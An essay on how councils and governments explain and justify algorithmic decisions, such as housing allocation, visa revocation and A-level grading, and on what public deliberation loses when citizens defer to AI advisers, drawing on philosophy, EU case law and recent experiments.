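Suppose the council has eight rooms this week and the system ranks a mother and her two children ninth. She asks why they didn't get a room. The council could send her any of three quite different answers, all of them true. It could say what would have changed the result:

> We could not offer you a room this week. Police recorded one call-out to your address in the past 90 days. If they had recorded two, you would have ranked seventh and we would have offered you a room.

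It could disclose the model and its data:

> The system combines 600 decision trees and uses 214 variables. The contractor trained it on 18,000 applications from 2019 to 2025. Your household scored 0.61. The variables that lowered your score most were police call-outs (−0.08), postcode group (−0.05) and months since last application (−0.03). The code and an anonymised sample of the data are on our website.

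Or it could justify the whole arrangement, including the choices people made in setting it up:

> We use this system to house people at risk of violence before anyone else. We decided that leaving a household in danger is four times as bad as giving a room to one that could have waited. The system relies on police records, so it probably underestimates the risk to people who do not call the police. Since we adopted it, more families with children and fewer single men have received rooms. The housing committee chose these priorities and will hear objections to them on 12 May.

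Only the last letter gives the mother any reason to think the refusal was right. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish explanations, which describe how someone reached a decision, from justifications, which give reasons meant to make the decision acceptable. But the mother may care more about getting a room next week than about whether the policy is acceptable, and the letter about call-outs looks more useful for that.

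### The case for counterfactuals

That letter is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change in the facts that would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give these explanations to anyone who asks, whether or not the decision was favourable and however much of it was automated. In their example, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000.

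They say a person might want an explanation so that she can understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. They argue that she can do all three without knowing how the system works inside. A counterfactual describes only how the result depended on facts outside the system, so a lender can give one while revealing very little about its model, and an applicant needs no training to understand it.

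In general form, a system returned the score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. If they had instead had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, and everything else had stayed the same, it would have returned *p*′. Usually many different changes would have been enough, so someone has to choose among them. In their experiments, Wachter and colleagues looked for the smallest change, and one of their ways of measuring it was

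*d* = |*v*₁ − *v*₁′|/*m*₁ + |*v*₂ − *v*₂′|/*m*₂ + …

where each *m* measures how much people typically differ on that variable. Suppose *m* is 1 for police call-outs and 6 for weeks since the last threat. One more call-out is then a change of 1/1 = 1. If the mother would also have got a room had her partner last threatened her three weeks later than he did, that is a change of only 3/6 = 0.5. By this measure, the council should have written to her about the threat. Wachter and colleagues accept that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to know about, and they recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

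Some counterfactuals are valuable as evidence even though nobody can act on them. In one test, a model predicted law students' performance from their earlier grades, LSAT admission test score and race. For two of the five people in the published examples, the change that would have produced an average prediction was a higher LSAT score and being white. Anyone who received that explanation would learn that the prediction depended on race. Counterfactuals can also expose simpler mistakes. If the council wrote that the family would have got a room "if you had children", the mother would know at once that it had the wrong file.

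Wachter and colleagues admit that counterfactuals cannot supply the statistics needed to check a system for racial bias. They also admit that the advice may fail, because the model may change before the person reapplies, or because changing one fact about her, such as her career, also changes others. They suggest that an organisation could promise the better result to anyone who meets the stated terms by a certain date. A bank could make that promise, but the council could not, because it would still have only eight rooms if ten more families followed its advice.

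### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

Wachter and colleagues present counterfactuals as something that organisations could offer cheaply, whatever the law requires. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that people have a moral right to explanations, in five steps:

1. People subject to hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
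2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore, people have a right to explanations from those who make decisions in such institutions.

Vredenburgh defines informed self-advocacy as a person's ability to have a say in the rules, plan her conduct around them, and get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. Teachers in Washington, D.C., lacked this ability after 2009, when the city began using a complex proprietary model to help decide which of them to fire. They could find nobody to explain the dismissals. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

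The third step needs defending, because a person might need only evidence that something is wrong. Vredenburgh's example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh doubts they would have known what to make of a "red" score. They would need to know why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

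Vredenburgh therefore thinks institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, which people need to contest a decision or comment on a proposed rule. A causal explanation states what generally brings about the outcome the rule is meant to identify, such as repaying a loan, so that people can plan. This differs from a counterfactual about the model. If typing without capital letters moved applicants up the housing list, the next applicant would learn from an accurate counterfactual to stop using capitals. Her causal explanation would describe what puts people in danger, which has nothing to do with capital letters.

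The fourth step faces a dilemma, because an explanation detailed enough to be accurate may be too complicated for most people to use, while a simple one may leave out what they need. Tailoring each explanation to its reader would avoid both problems but cost too much. Vredenburgh answers that institutions need only explain the general rules, as long as people can also get free help from experts and advocates. She quotes an Indiana state senator on the effects of automating the state's welfare system. Claimants who received a notice saying "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which form or signature was missing.

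Knowing the general rules behind a decision can help individuals, as Vredenburgh shows with Robodebt, the Australian benefits scheme. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months of the year and nothing in the other six, when she claimed benefits. Robodebt averaged incomes over the year, so it would treat her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she claimed. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people like her could see what had gone wrong and correct it without a detailed account of their own cases.

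This works less well when the published rules only approximate what the system does. Suppose a simplified set of rules gives the same answer as the housing system in 92% of cases. The council would then send 8 families in every 100 an explanation that does not fit their result, probably those with unusual circumstances, who most need a proper one. Vredenburgh allows explanations to be more or less accurate depending on the stakes. If an important decision imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, the right she defends rules out a system whose rules they have no opportunity to understand, but more abstract explanations may be enough if the decision distributes benefits. The mother is in the same danger whether the law entitles her to a room or merely lets the council offer one, yet in the second case she might be owed only a more abstract explanation.

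### Power to and power over

Counterfactuals have an ethical defence as well as a practical one. According to *The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), some writers treat recourse, the ability to get a decision reversed by acting on an explanation, as a gold standard for explaining AI. The ethical defence is that people cannot make long-term plans if a bureaucracy can upset those plans in ways they cannot reverse.

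In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk agrees that a correct counterfactual gives people the power to get what they want. But she argues that it also gives the state power over them, because they can't examine the reasons behind the advice and must take it on authority. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that informs parents what they would have to change to keep their child. The advice might be to keep appointments, stop drinking, or move house. Parents would have little choice but to follow it, even if it made no sense to them.

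The letter about call-outs has the same effect. It gives the mother a reason to call the police again, perhaps while her partner is in the house. The council has not ordered her to do this, but someone chose to mention call-outs rather than any of the other changes that would have got her a room, and that choice may affect her safety. The letter also implies that the refusal was due to something about her, when it was equally due to the number of rooms and the weight the council gives to police records. Pamuk adds that people who comply with such advice make the system more accurate by conforming to its patterns, and that this accuracy makes the system harder to reform.

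A human caseworker can give intrusive advice too, and withholding the counterfactual would hardly make the mother freer. Pamuk answers that parents can question and argue with a caseworker, whose advice is also more likely to make sense to them. This seems right, but it is a reason to provide a caseworker along with the counterfactual, and not much of a reason to keep the counterfactual from someone who wants it.

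Pamuk objects that disclosure mainly empowers experts. It gives the public more technical detail than most people can follow and too little explanation of what it means. An expert has to select and explain the details, and that expert often works for the company that built the system. The expert also has to decide what counts as bias before looking for it. Officials who don't understand their own systems depend on such experts almost as much as residents do.

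Much depends on whom the expert answers to. A tenants' union that hires a statistician can replace her if she neglects its members' interests, and Vredenburgh's free advocates could be similarly independent. Pamuk has in mind intermediaries like a specialist on the contractor's payroll. She accepts that transparency can make decisions easier to contest, but thinks it needs to be combined with other checks on the experts' power.

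### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk distinguishes five things that officials might justify: the decision in a particular case, the rule that produced it, the target that the system pursues, how and how well its makers trained it to pursue that target, and its effects on society. Counterfactuals and disclosure mainly address the case and the rule. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the target, the training and the effects, which she calls a system-level justification. The council's third letter is a short example. Its author has to know what the council wanted, which mistakes it preferred to risk, and who has gained and lost, but not why the system gave one family 0.61.

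Pamuk applies the idea to three cases, starting with "Catch and Revoke", a policy US secretary of state Marco Rubio announced in March 2025. The State Department would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of students the tool identified. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government did not show students the evidence against them or explain how it used the tool. It initially cited a 1952 immigration law, but in later notices it mentioned only a criminal-records check, so it is unclear how many of the 1,400 revocations began with the AI search.

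A student in this case might learn from a counterfactual that she would have kept her visa if she had not posted a certain slogan. Other students would learn what not to say, and the government would have more control over their speech. Disclosure might produce a list of heavily weighted phrases. If verses from the Quran were on it, people would suspect bias, but only specialists could investigate further. Pamuk would ask the government how it defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts it used as examples, whether it looked for supporters of all terrorist groups equally, and how many mistaken revocations it would accept to avoid missing one sympathiser. Any citizen could understand the answers and object to them.

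The second case is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. British universities use these grades to select students. The algorithm used no machine learning. It combined each school's past results with the school's ranking of its current students, so a brilliant student at a school with few recent top grades was unlikely to get one. According to Pamuk, almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. A counterfactual explanation would have encouraged these students to raise their rank within the school, which they could do only if another student's rank fell.

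The government did explain its aims here, which were to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Pamuk thinks this explanation let the public trace the harm to particular choices, and that it led to protests and to the resignations of the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department. Students with disappointing grades hardly needed an explanation to be angry, but it probably helped them see that their grades were part of a pattern affecting state schools and identify who was responsible.

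Pamuk uses this case against Lazar. She argues that the algorithm met his procedural standards, because ministers had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. The public condemned it anyway, for favouring private schools. But her reading of Lazar is rather narrow, because he also asks governments to show that a system makes the right decisions for the right reasons, and the results of students who left a school years ago are a poor reason for marking down a current student.

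Her third case, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, is unusually open. When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the tool estimates the risk of maltreatment from records that include welfare, health, homelessness and jail data. Call screeners use the score, along with their own judgement, to decide whether to send an investigator. The county published much of its data and its methods, and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about the tool's effects. According to Pamuk, its designers reported less racial bias, and a county-commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Another study found racial disparities in the predictions, which screeners reduced because they mistrusted the tool, and one critic argued that it discriminates against poor families. Pamuk objects that this has remained a debate among academics. She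 writes that county officials have not defended their choices in a forum that reaches the families most affected.

### Testing Pamuk's proposal

A system-level justification can be sound and still not help someone the council has wronged. If a clerk has attached another household's records to the mother's application, everything in the third letter is still true. She needs to know what the council believed about her, which the counterfactual might reveal. Pamuk can accept this, because she presents political accountability as a supplement to court challenges. And when the fault lies in the general method, as it did with Robodebt, explaining the method helps individuals too. But a mistake in one file does not show up in the figures for the whole city, and the mother would be worse off if she gave up the counterfactual for a better public debate.

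Pamuk argues that citizens set the standards, through politics. She borrows the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between two kinds of accountability. In forensic accountability, someone judges an official's conduct against established norms, usually legal ones. In agent-centred accountability, an agent answers to the people she works for, and they choose the criteria. Pamuk thinks the agent-centred kind is appropriate for a new algorithm, because the algorithm creates winners and losers whom no legislature chose, which makes it more like a new policy than an application of existing law. In her view, officials may therefore appeal to the partisan values of the government in power. She criticises Binns for judging algorithms by what all reasonable people could accept, because this treats citizens as an audience for justifications and leaves them little to decide.

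Her own cases show why some fixed standards are needed. Foreign students can't vote in American elections, so a government could answer all her questions about "Catch and Revoke", satisfy most voters, and keep revoking visas for political speech. People who need emergency housing can vote, but there aren't many of them, and a majority might be happy with a system that treats them badly. Politics can reasonably settle whether danger should count for more than disability, but it can't be the only protection for people the majority dislikes or never thinks about. Binns's standard at least gives them an objection that doesn't depend on winning a vote.

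It is also doubtful whether officials can sincerely justify a system they don't understand. They can give some of the justification Pamuk asks for. A councillor can sincerely explain why the council wanted to put danger first without knowing anything about decision trees. The minutes of the meeting at which the council bought the system would show whether that was the aim or whether the council just chose the cheapest system. The system's effects are harder to justify. If fewer single men now get rooms, the councillor can report the fall from the council's records, but she may not know whether the men ranked lower because they were in less danger or because the system had learned an old prejudice against them, and she can't honestly defend the fall until somebody finds out.

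Finding out how a tool affects people takes experts, so Pamuk's proposal does not remove the dependence on experts that she criticises in disclosure. In Allegheny County, officials who tried to explain how the tool had affected black families would have had to choose among studies that disagree. They could still tell the families about the disagreement and explain why they thought the tool was worth using anyway. That would be a sincere justification, though a less comfortable one than the designers' claim that the tool increases accuracy and equity.

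### What data-protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents to it, or EU or national law authorises it. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that Article 15 provides one.

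In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU first ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, according to the National Law Review. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a consumer who was then refused credit, as Thomas Helbing recounts in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The agency had argued that it only produced the score, and that any harm came from the independent decision of whoever used it. After the ruling, officials who nearly always follow a housing list would be in a weak position to claim that they make the decisions themselves. But the case involved a separate company and a contract, so a court would have to extend the ruling to cover a council's use of its own list.

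In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled what the person can then ask for. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which carried out the assessment, had given her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and claimed that trade secrecy protected it from telling her more.

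The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, so that they can express their views and contest the decision. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The disclosure letter to the mother, with its 600 trees and 214 variables, would probably fail this test. The counterfactual letter would do better. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law generally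 did.

These rights are narrower than they may appear for someone dealing with a council. Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision when the automated decision is allowed because of a contract or consent. When a law authorises the system, as one probably would for public housing, Article 22 leaves it to that law to provide suitable safeguards. Neither article requires anything like Pamuk's system-level justification. CK is entitled to learn how Dun & Bradstreet used her personal data, but it is much less clear that she is entitled to learn why anyone thought those data should determine who gets a phone contract, or how the scoring has affected other people.

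## What public reasoning loses when citizens defer

The council's third letter told the mother that the housing committee would hear objections on 12 May. Suppose the committee also asks 101 residents, chosen by lot, to vote on changes to the system. They receive the published priorities, the figures and a month to think. Most of them are busy, so they ask an AI model, usually the same one, how to vote, and they follow its advice. Hardly any of them have thought about the explanation the council gave them.

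### What citizens' reasoning is for

Whether this matters depends on what citizens' reasoning is for, and one answer is that it improves decisions. The American philosopher John Dewey wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if a shoemaker knows best how to mend it. A resident who has slept in a car can tell the panel things that no file contains. But she could also give the adviser that information and leave the conclusion to it. If the adviser is usually right, residents who overrule it will often make the decision worse, just as the housing officers did. So if the adviser is accurate, citizens' reasoning seems to improve decisions little beyond the information they provide, unless a group of people thinking separately has some advantage that no single judge has.

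John Stuart Mill emphasised what reasoning does for the people who do it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a despot good and wise enough to run everything well, and asked what sort of human beings would live under him. He expected them to become passive, because people don't exercise their judgement on matters that someone else will settle. An accurate adviser does not remove this concern and may strengthen it, since people have less reason to practise when the adviser is seldom wrong. Mill's argument assumes that deferring weakens people's abilities, which is an empirical claim, and that these abilities are worth keeping. Few people regret being unable to navigate by the stars, but political judgement is harder to give up, because citizens need it to notice when an adviser no longer deserves their trust.

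On a third view, reasoning together is what makes a decision the citizens' own. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that people who live under laws should be able to see themselves as having written those laws, and that this takes open discussion in which anyone may give reasons and challenge them. The standard of public reason requires that citizens could accept a justification, and Habermas also wants them to take part in working it out. Dewey similarly thought that the discussion by which a majority forms matters more than counting the votes. On this view, an adviser's accuracy doesn't make a decision the citizens' own, just as a ghostwriter's talent doesn't make a speech the speaker's own.

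People have always borrowed political opinions from parties, churches, unions and newspapers. A nurse who votes as her union recommends still casts her own vote, because she joined the union for its shared aims and can argue at its meetings or leave. So a citizen can own a decision without working everything out for herself. She probably does need other citizens to be arguing about the reasons somewhere, and to be able to join them. The nurse can rely on this while only some people defer, but if nearly everyone defers to the same model, there is no argument left for her to join.

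### One adviser and 101 voters

Separate judges do have an advantage over a single one, and it is possible to calculate how large it is. Suppose the panel faces a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, such as whether a proposed change would house more families in danger. Each of the 101 residents has a 60% chance of being right. Their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

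*P*(*k*) = 101! / (*k*! (101 − *k*)!) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

The majority is right whenever *k* is at least 51, and summing *P*(*k*) from *k* = 51 to 101 gives about 0.98. On average 60.6 residents are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is wrong only when the number who are right falls about two standard deviations or more below average. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as his jury theorem, in 1785.

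If all 101 residents follow an adviser that is right 90% of the time, the panel is right exactly when the adviser is. Its accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, even though each resident is now right much more often.

Suppose instead that only 30 follow the adviser and the other 71 judge independently. When the adviser is right, the panel needs 21 of the 71 to be right for a correct majority, which is almost certain. When the adviser is wrong, it needs 51 of the 71 to be right, which happens about 3% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 90%.

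| Residents who follow the adviser | Panel is right when the adviser is right | Panel is right when the adviser is wrong | Panel is right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | over 99% | 81% | 98% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 34% | 93% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 3% | 90% |
| 101 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Ten followers do no harm, because the other members can usually outvote them when the adviser is wrong. Thirty are enough to make the panel wrong about as often as the adviser, even though the other 71 members still think for themselves.

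But real voters aren't independent, because they read the same newspapers and share the same prejudices. Suppose that a misleading news story leaves each resident with only a 40% chance of being right on one question in five, and that the chance is 65% on the other four. Each resident is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority almost always gets the misleading questions wrong. The panel is therefore right only about 80% of the time and would do better to follow the adviser. Discussion also makes people's votes depend on one another, so anyone who defends public deliberation has to accept some loss of independence. That loss may be worth accepting if deliberation makes each person more accurate, but it doesn't follow from the theorem that deliberation does this.

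If the adviser were accurate enough, say right 99% of the time, the panel would do better to follow it than to vote independently. The residents' own ability matters just as much. If each is right 55% of the time, an independent majority is right about 84% of the time, which is worse than the 90% adviser. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is nearly always wrong.

The theorem therefore gives little reason to avoid consulting an adviser, but it does give good reason to worry about how many people consult the same one. The same concern applies across cities. If ten cities hold independent panels, their occasional mistakes will mostly be on different questions, so each city can learn from the other nine. If all ten follow the same model, they will make the same mistakes, and none of them can learn from a city that did something different.

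### Borrowed facts and borrowed morals

The residents also have to vote on whether danger should count for more than disability. Many people who would take an expert's word on the likelihood of an attack would find it odd to take anyone's word on that question. The philosopher Alison Hills offers an explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She describes a woman who enjoys eating meat and realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, the woman asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills is willing to suppose that the woman now knows this, but the woman still lacks moral understanding, which is a grasp of *why* eating meat is wrong. Someone with this understanding can explain the reasons in her own words and work out what they imply in a new case.

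Hills thinks adults should usually aim for moral understanding rather than just moral knowledge, because they need understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. We rarely expect the same for factual matters. Nobody faults a driver for avoiding a bridge because an engineer said it was unsafe, even if she doesn't understand the engineering. But a resident who votes to give people in danger priority for housing only because an AI model advised it can't justify her vote to a disabled man facing another winter in his car. She also can't tell whether the reasons for that priority apply to a family whose landlord is threatening them.

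David Enoch, who criticised Estlund's acceptability requirement, defends deference in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). In his example, his country goes to war from time to time. He tends to support each war at first and change his mind later, while a friend tends to see from the start that the war is wrong. Enoch argues that he should defer to the friend when the next war comes, because insisting on his own judgement would expose other people to a greater risk of injustice for the sake of his own moral growth. In the housing case, if the panel gets the priorities wrong, the harm falls on the mother rather than on the resident who wanted to think for herself.

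Enoch's argument is hard to resist when one person must act soon and has good evidence that someone else judges better. Enoch and Hills could also agree that he should defer now and try to understand later. But Enoch knows his friend is reliable only from having come to see, after earlier wars, that the friend had been right, so he can't always defer. The argument is weaker for a whole electorate than for one voter. If a few residents defer, others can still explain the decision to the man in the car, but if they all defer, the only explanation he can get is the model's. He can't persuade any of them that this explanation is mistaken, because none of them based their vote on it.

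### Persuasion without deference

People can also lose control of their opinions without deciding to defer. In *Democracy, Epistemic Agency, and AI* (2023), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that AI can weaken citizens' epistemic agency, which is their control over forming and revising their beliefs. He argues that it can do so through manipulation and misinformation, by enclosing people in bubbles of like-minded opinion, and by making statistical outputs the default form of knowledge. He also worries that people will lose confidence in their ability to form political beliefs.

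There is now good evidence on how strongly AI can influence opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

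The difference seems to come mainly from volume. The models averaged 294 words a message, and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had returned after about eight hours of coaching. The limit also cut the models' checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

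Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so they weren't deferring to AI as such. They heard arguments and changed their minds, which is what public reasoning is meant to make possible. But they couldn't check the arguments. A resident who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes may feel better informed than one who asks for the answer, yet have no more control over what she comes to believe.

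The effects had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. All the conversations were in writing, between strangers, and the participants were paid. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade. The results therefore apply more directly to a campaign trying to win the panel's votes than to a resident asking a chatbot for help.

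An experiment closer to the resident's case gave more encouraging results. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models, most about policy proposals and the rest about travel. They compared the changes in opinion with those from four deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and answers the same survey before and after. On average, talking to a model about the proposals tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had, while talking about travel did not. If deliberative polls are a good standard, the models' influence was broadly of the right kind. But as Hewitt and colleagues point out, opinions can move in the same direction for different reasons.

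### Losing the skill

Mill's fear that people who defer will lose the ability to judge is partly testable. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people problems with fractions. A randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant for help until the last three problems, when the researchers removed it without warning. In the first experiment, this group solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for people who had never had the assistant. That gap may be too large because the researchers excluded people who had solved very few of the early problems, and the assistant could have helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, the researchers selected people by a test they took before getting any help, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

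How people used the assistant seems to matter. Those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who mostly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without the assistant. Participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although their scores on the earlier test did not differ significantly. A school trial found a similar contrast. In a study of about 1,000 high-school students, Bastani and colleagues gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). Those students did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in an exam without GPT-4. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm.

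Judging the news is part of what citizens do. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a study in which 67 people spent a month deciding whether news headlines and images were real or fake, and discussed their answers with an AI system. They were on average 21% more accurate with its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start. The sample was small, and boredom might account for some of the fall.

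Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study of several colonoscopy centres, where doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors weren't randomly assigned, so something else may have changed too. Similarly, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, against 3.86 for those who hadn't, but slower learners may be more likely to ask for help.

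*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* warns that results like these do not establish lasting loss of skill. They are also far from Mill's subject, since fractions have right answers and housing priorities may not. They support a narrower worry, which is that residents on the panel who ask the model for an answer get less practice than those who ask it to explain the figures, and they would need that practice to notice a bad answer next year.

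### Thinking alike

Given the jury calculation, it matters whether AI makes people's opinions more alike. In *DeliberationBench*, opinions spread out by about a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 10 after people talked with the models, though this change didn't differ significantly from the one in the group that talked about travel. The deliberative polls had brought opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left that gap roughly unchanged. A resident who talks to a chatbot may learn much of what she would have learned at a meeting, but without meeting anyone who disagrees with her.

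The six models, each from a different company, also had very similar effects on people's opinions. If chatbots generally have such similar effects, residents who use competing ones may be less independent than they seem, and the panel could lose most of its advantage over a single judge even if no supplier dominates.

Sameness in opinions is easier to see when AI speaks for people. For *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, then writes opinions and ranks proposals for her. She can correct anything it writes. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agents wrote after interviewing the user about the topic.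 In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the measure partly reflects wording and only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on the models' usual views rather than on information about their users. A resident who sent such an agent to the panel might find that its vote reflected the model's usual views more than her own.

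### AI that helps people deliberate

AI does not have to weaken public reasoning. The best-known attempt to strengthen it is the Habermas Machine, which is designed to write statements that people with different views can all endorse. It looks for common ground between them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by the system's developers, defines common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs.

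Participants in groups of up to five write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predictions as if they were votes. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves. They write criticisms of the winner, and the system uses these to produce revised statements for another round of ranking.

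Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased, and groups were less divided afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the machine's statements at more than 56%. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that, after the round of criticism, the machine tended to give minority views more weight than their numbers warranted.

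The developers named the machine after Habermas, but it may not fit his theory. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an objection by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas thought people need some agreement before they can argue properly, but he never said that deliberation should aim at consensus. The developers can reply that the machine could equally well produce a statement of what a group agrees and disagrees about. Such a statement would help the panel more than a paragraph about danger and disability that is vague enough for everybody to sign.

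A related criticism is that the participants never talk to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the experiment, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* accepts that people who communicate only through the machine may miss the trust and empathy that can grow when people share a room. But they can be franker, and far more of them can take part. The essay imagines 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then across the whole city. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, making it easier to see where an opinion had disappeared.

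In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used AI to let people hear from each other. An AI interviewer asked people about their lives and their views on issues such as the minimum wage. Other participants could then explore a chart of the interviewees' predicted positions and hear recordings of them describing their experiences. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, everyone learned of decisions that went against their own preferences. Those who had explored the chart trusted the process more, saw the decisions as more legitimate, and felt they understood other people better. Exploring the chart did not consistently make them more willing to engage with people who disagreed. The experiment measured perceived legitimacy, not whether the decisions were actually legitimate. But learning what lies behind other people's views is part of what Habermas and Dewey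 wanted from public discussion, and participants learned some of this from people's own voices, alongside summaries written by a language model.

An even more modest use of AI is to have it only ask questions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to prepare in one of three ways before discussing a policy by text in groups of three. Some talked for seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, help them separate what they knew from what they assumed, and have them imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

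The groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions, as measured by how well people justified their positions, respected counterarguments and looked for agreement. About 62% of these groups scored above the median group from the video condition (50% would have meant no difference). Writing alone didn't detectably improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than watching the video did. So thinking for oneself is not always better than thinking with a machine's help. By the end, people in all three conditions had changed their opinions by about the same amount, which suggests that the chatbot hadn't steered them.

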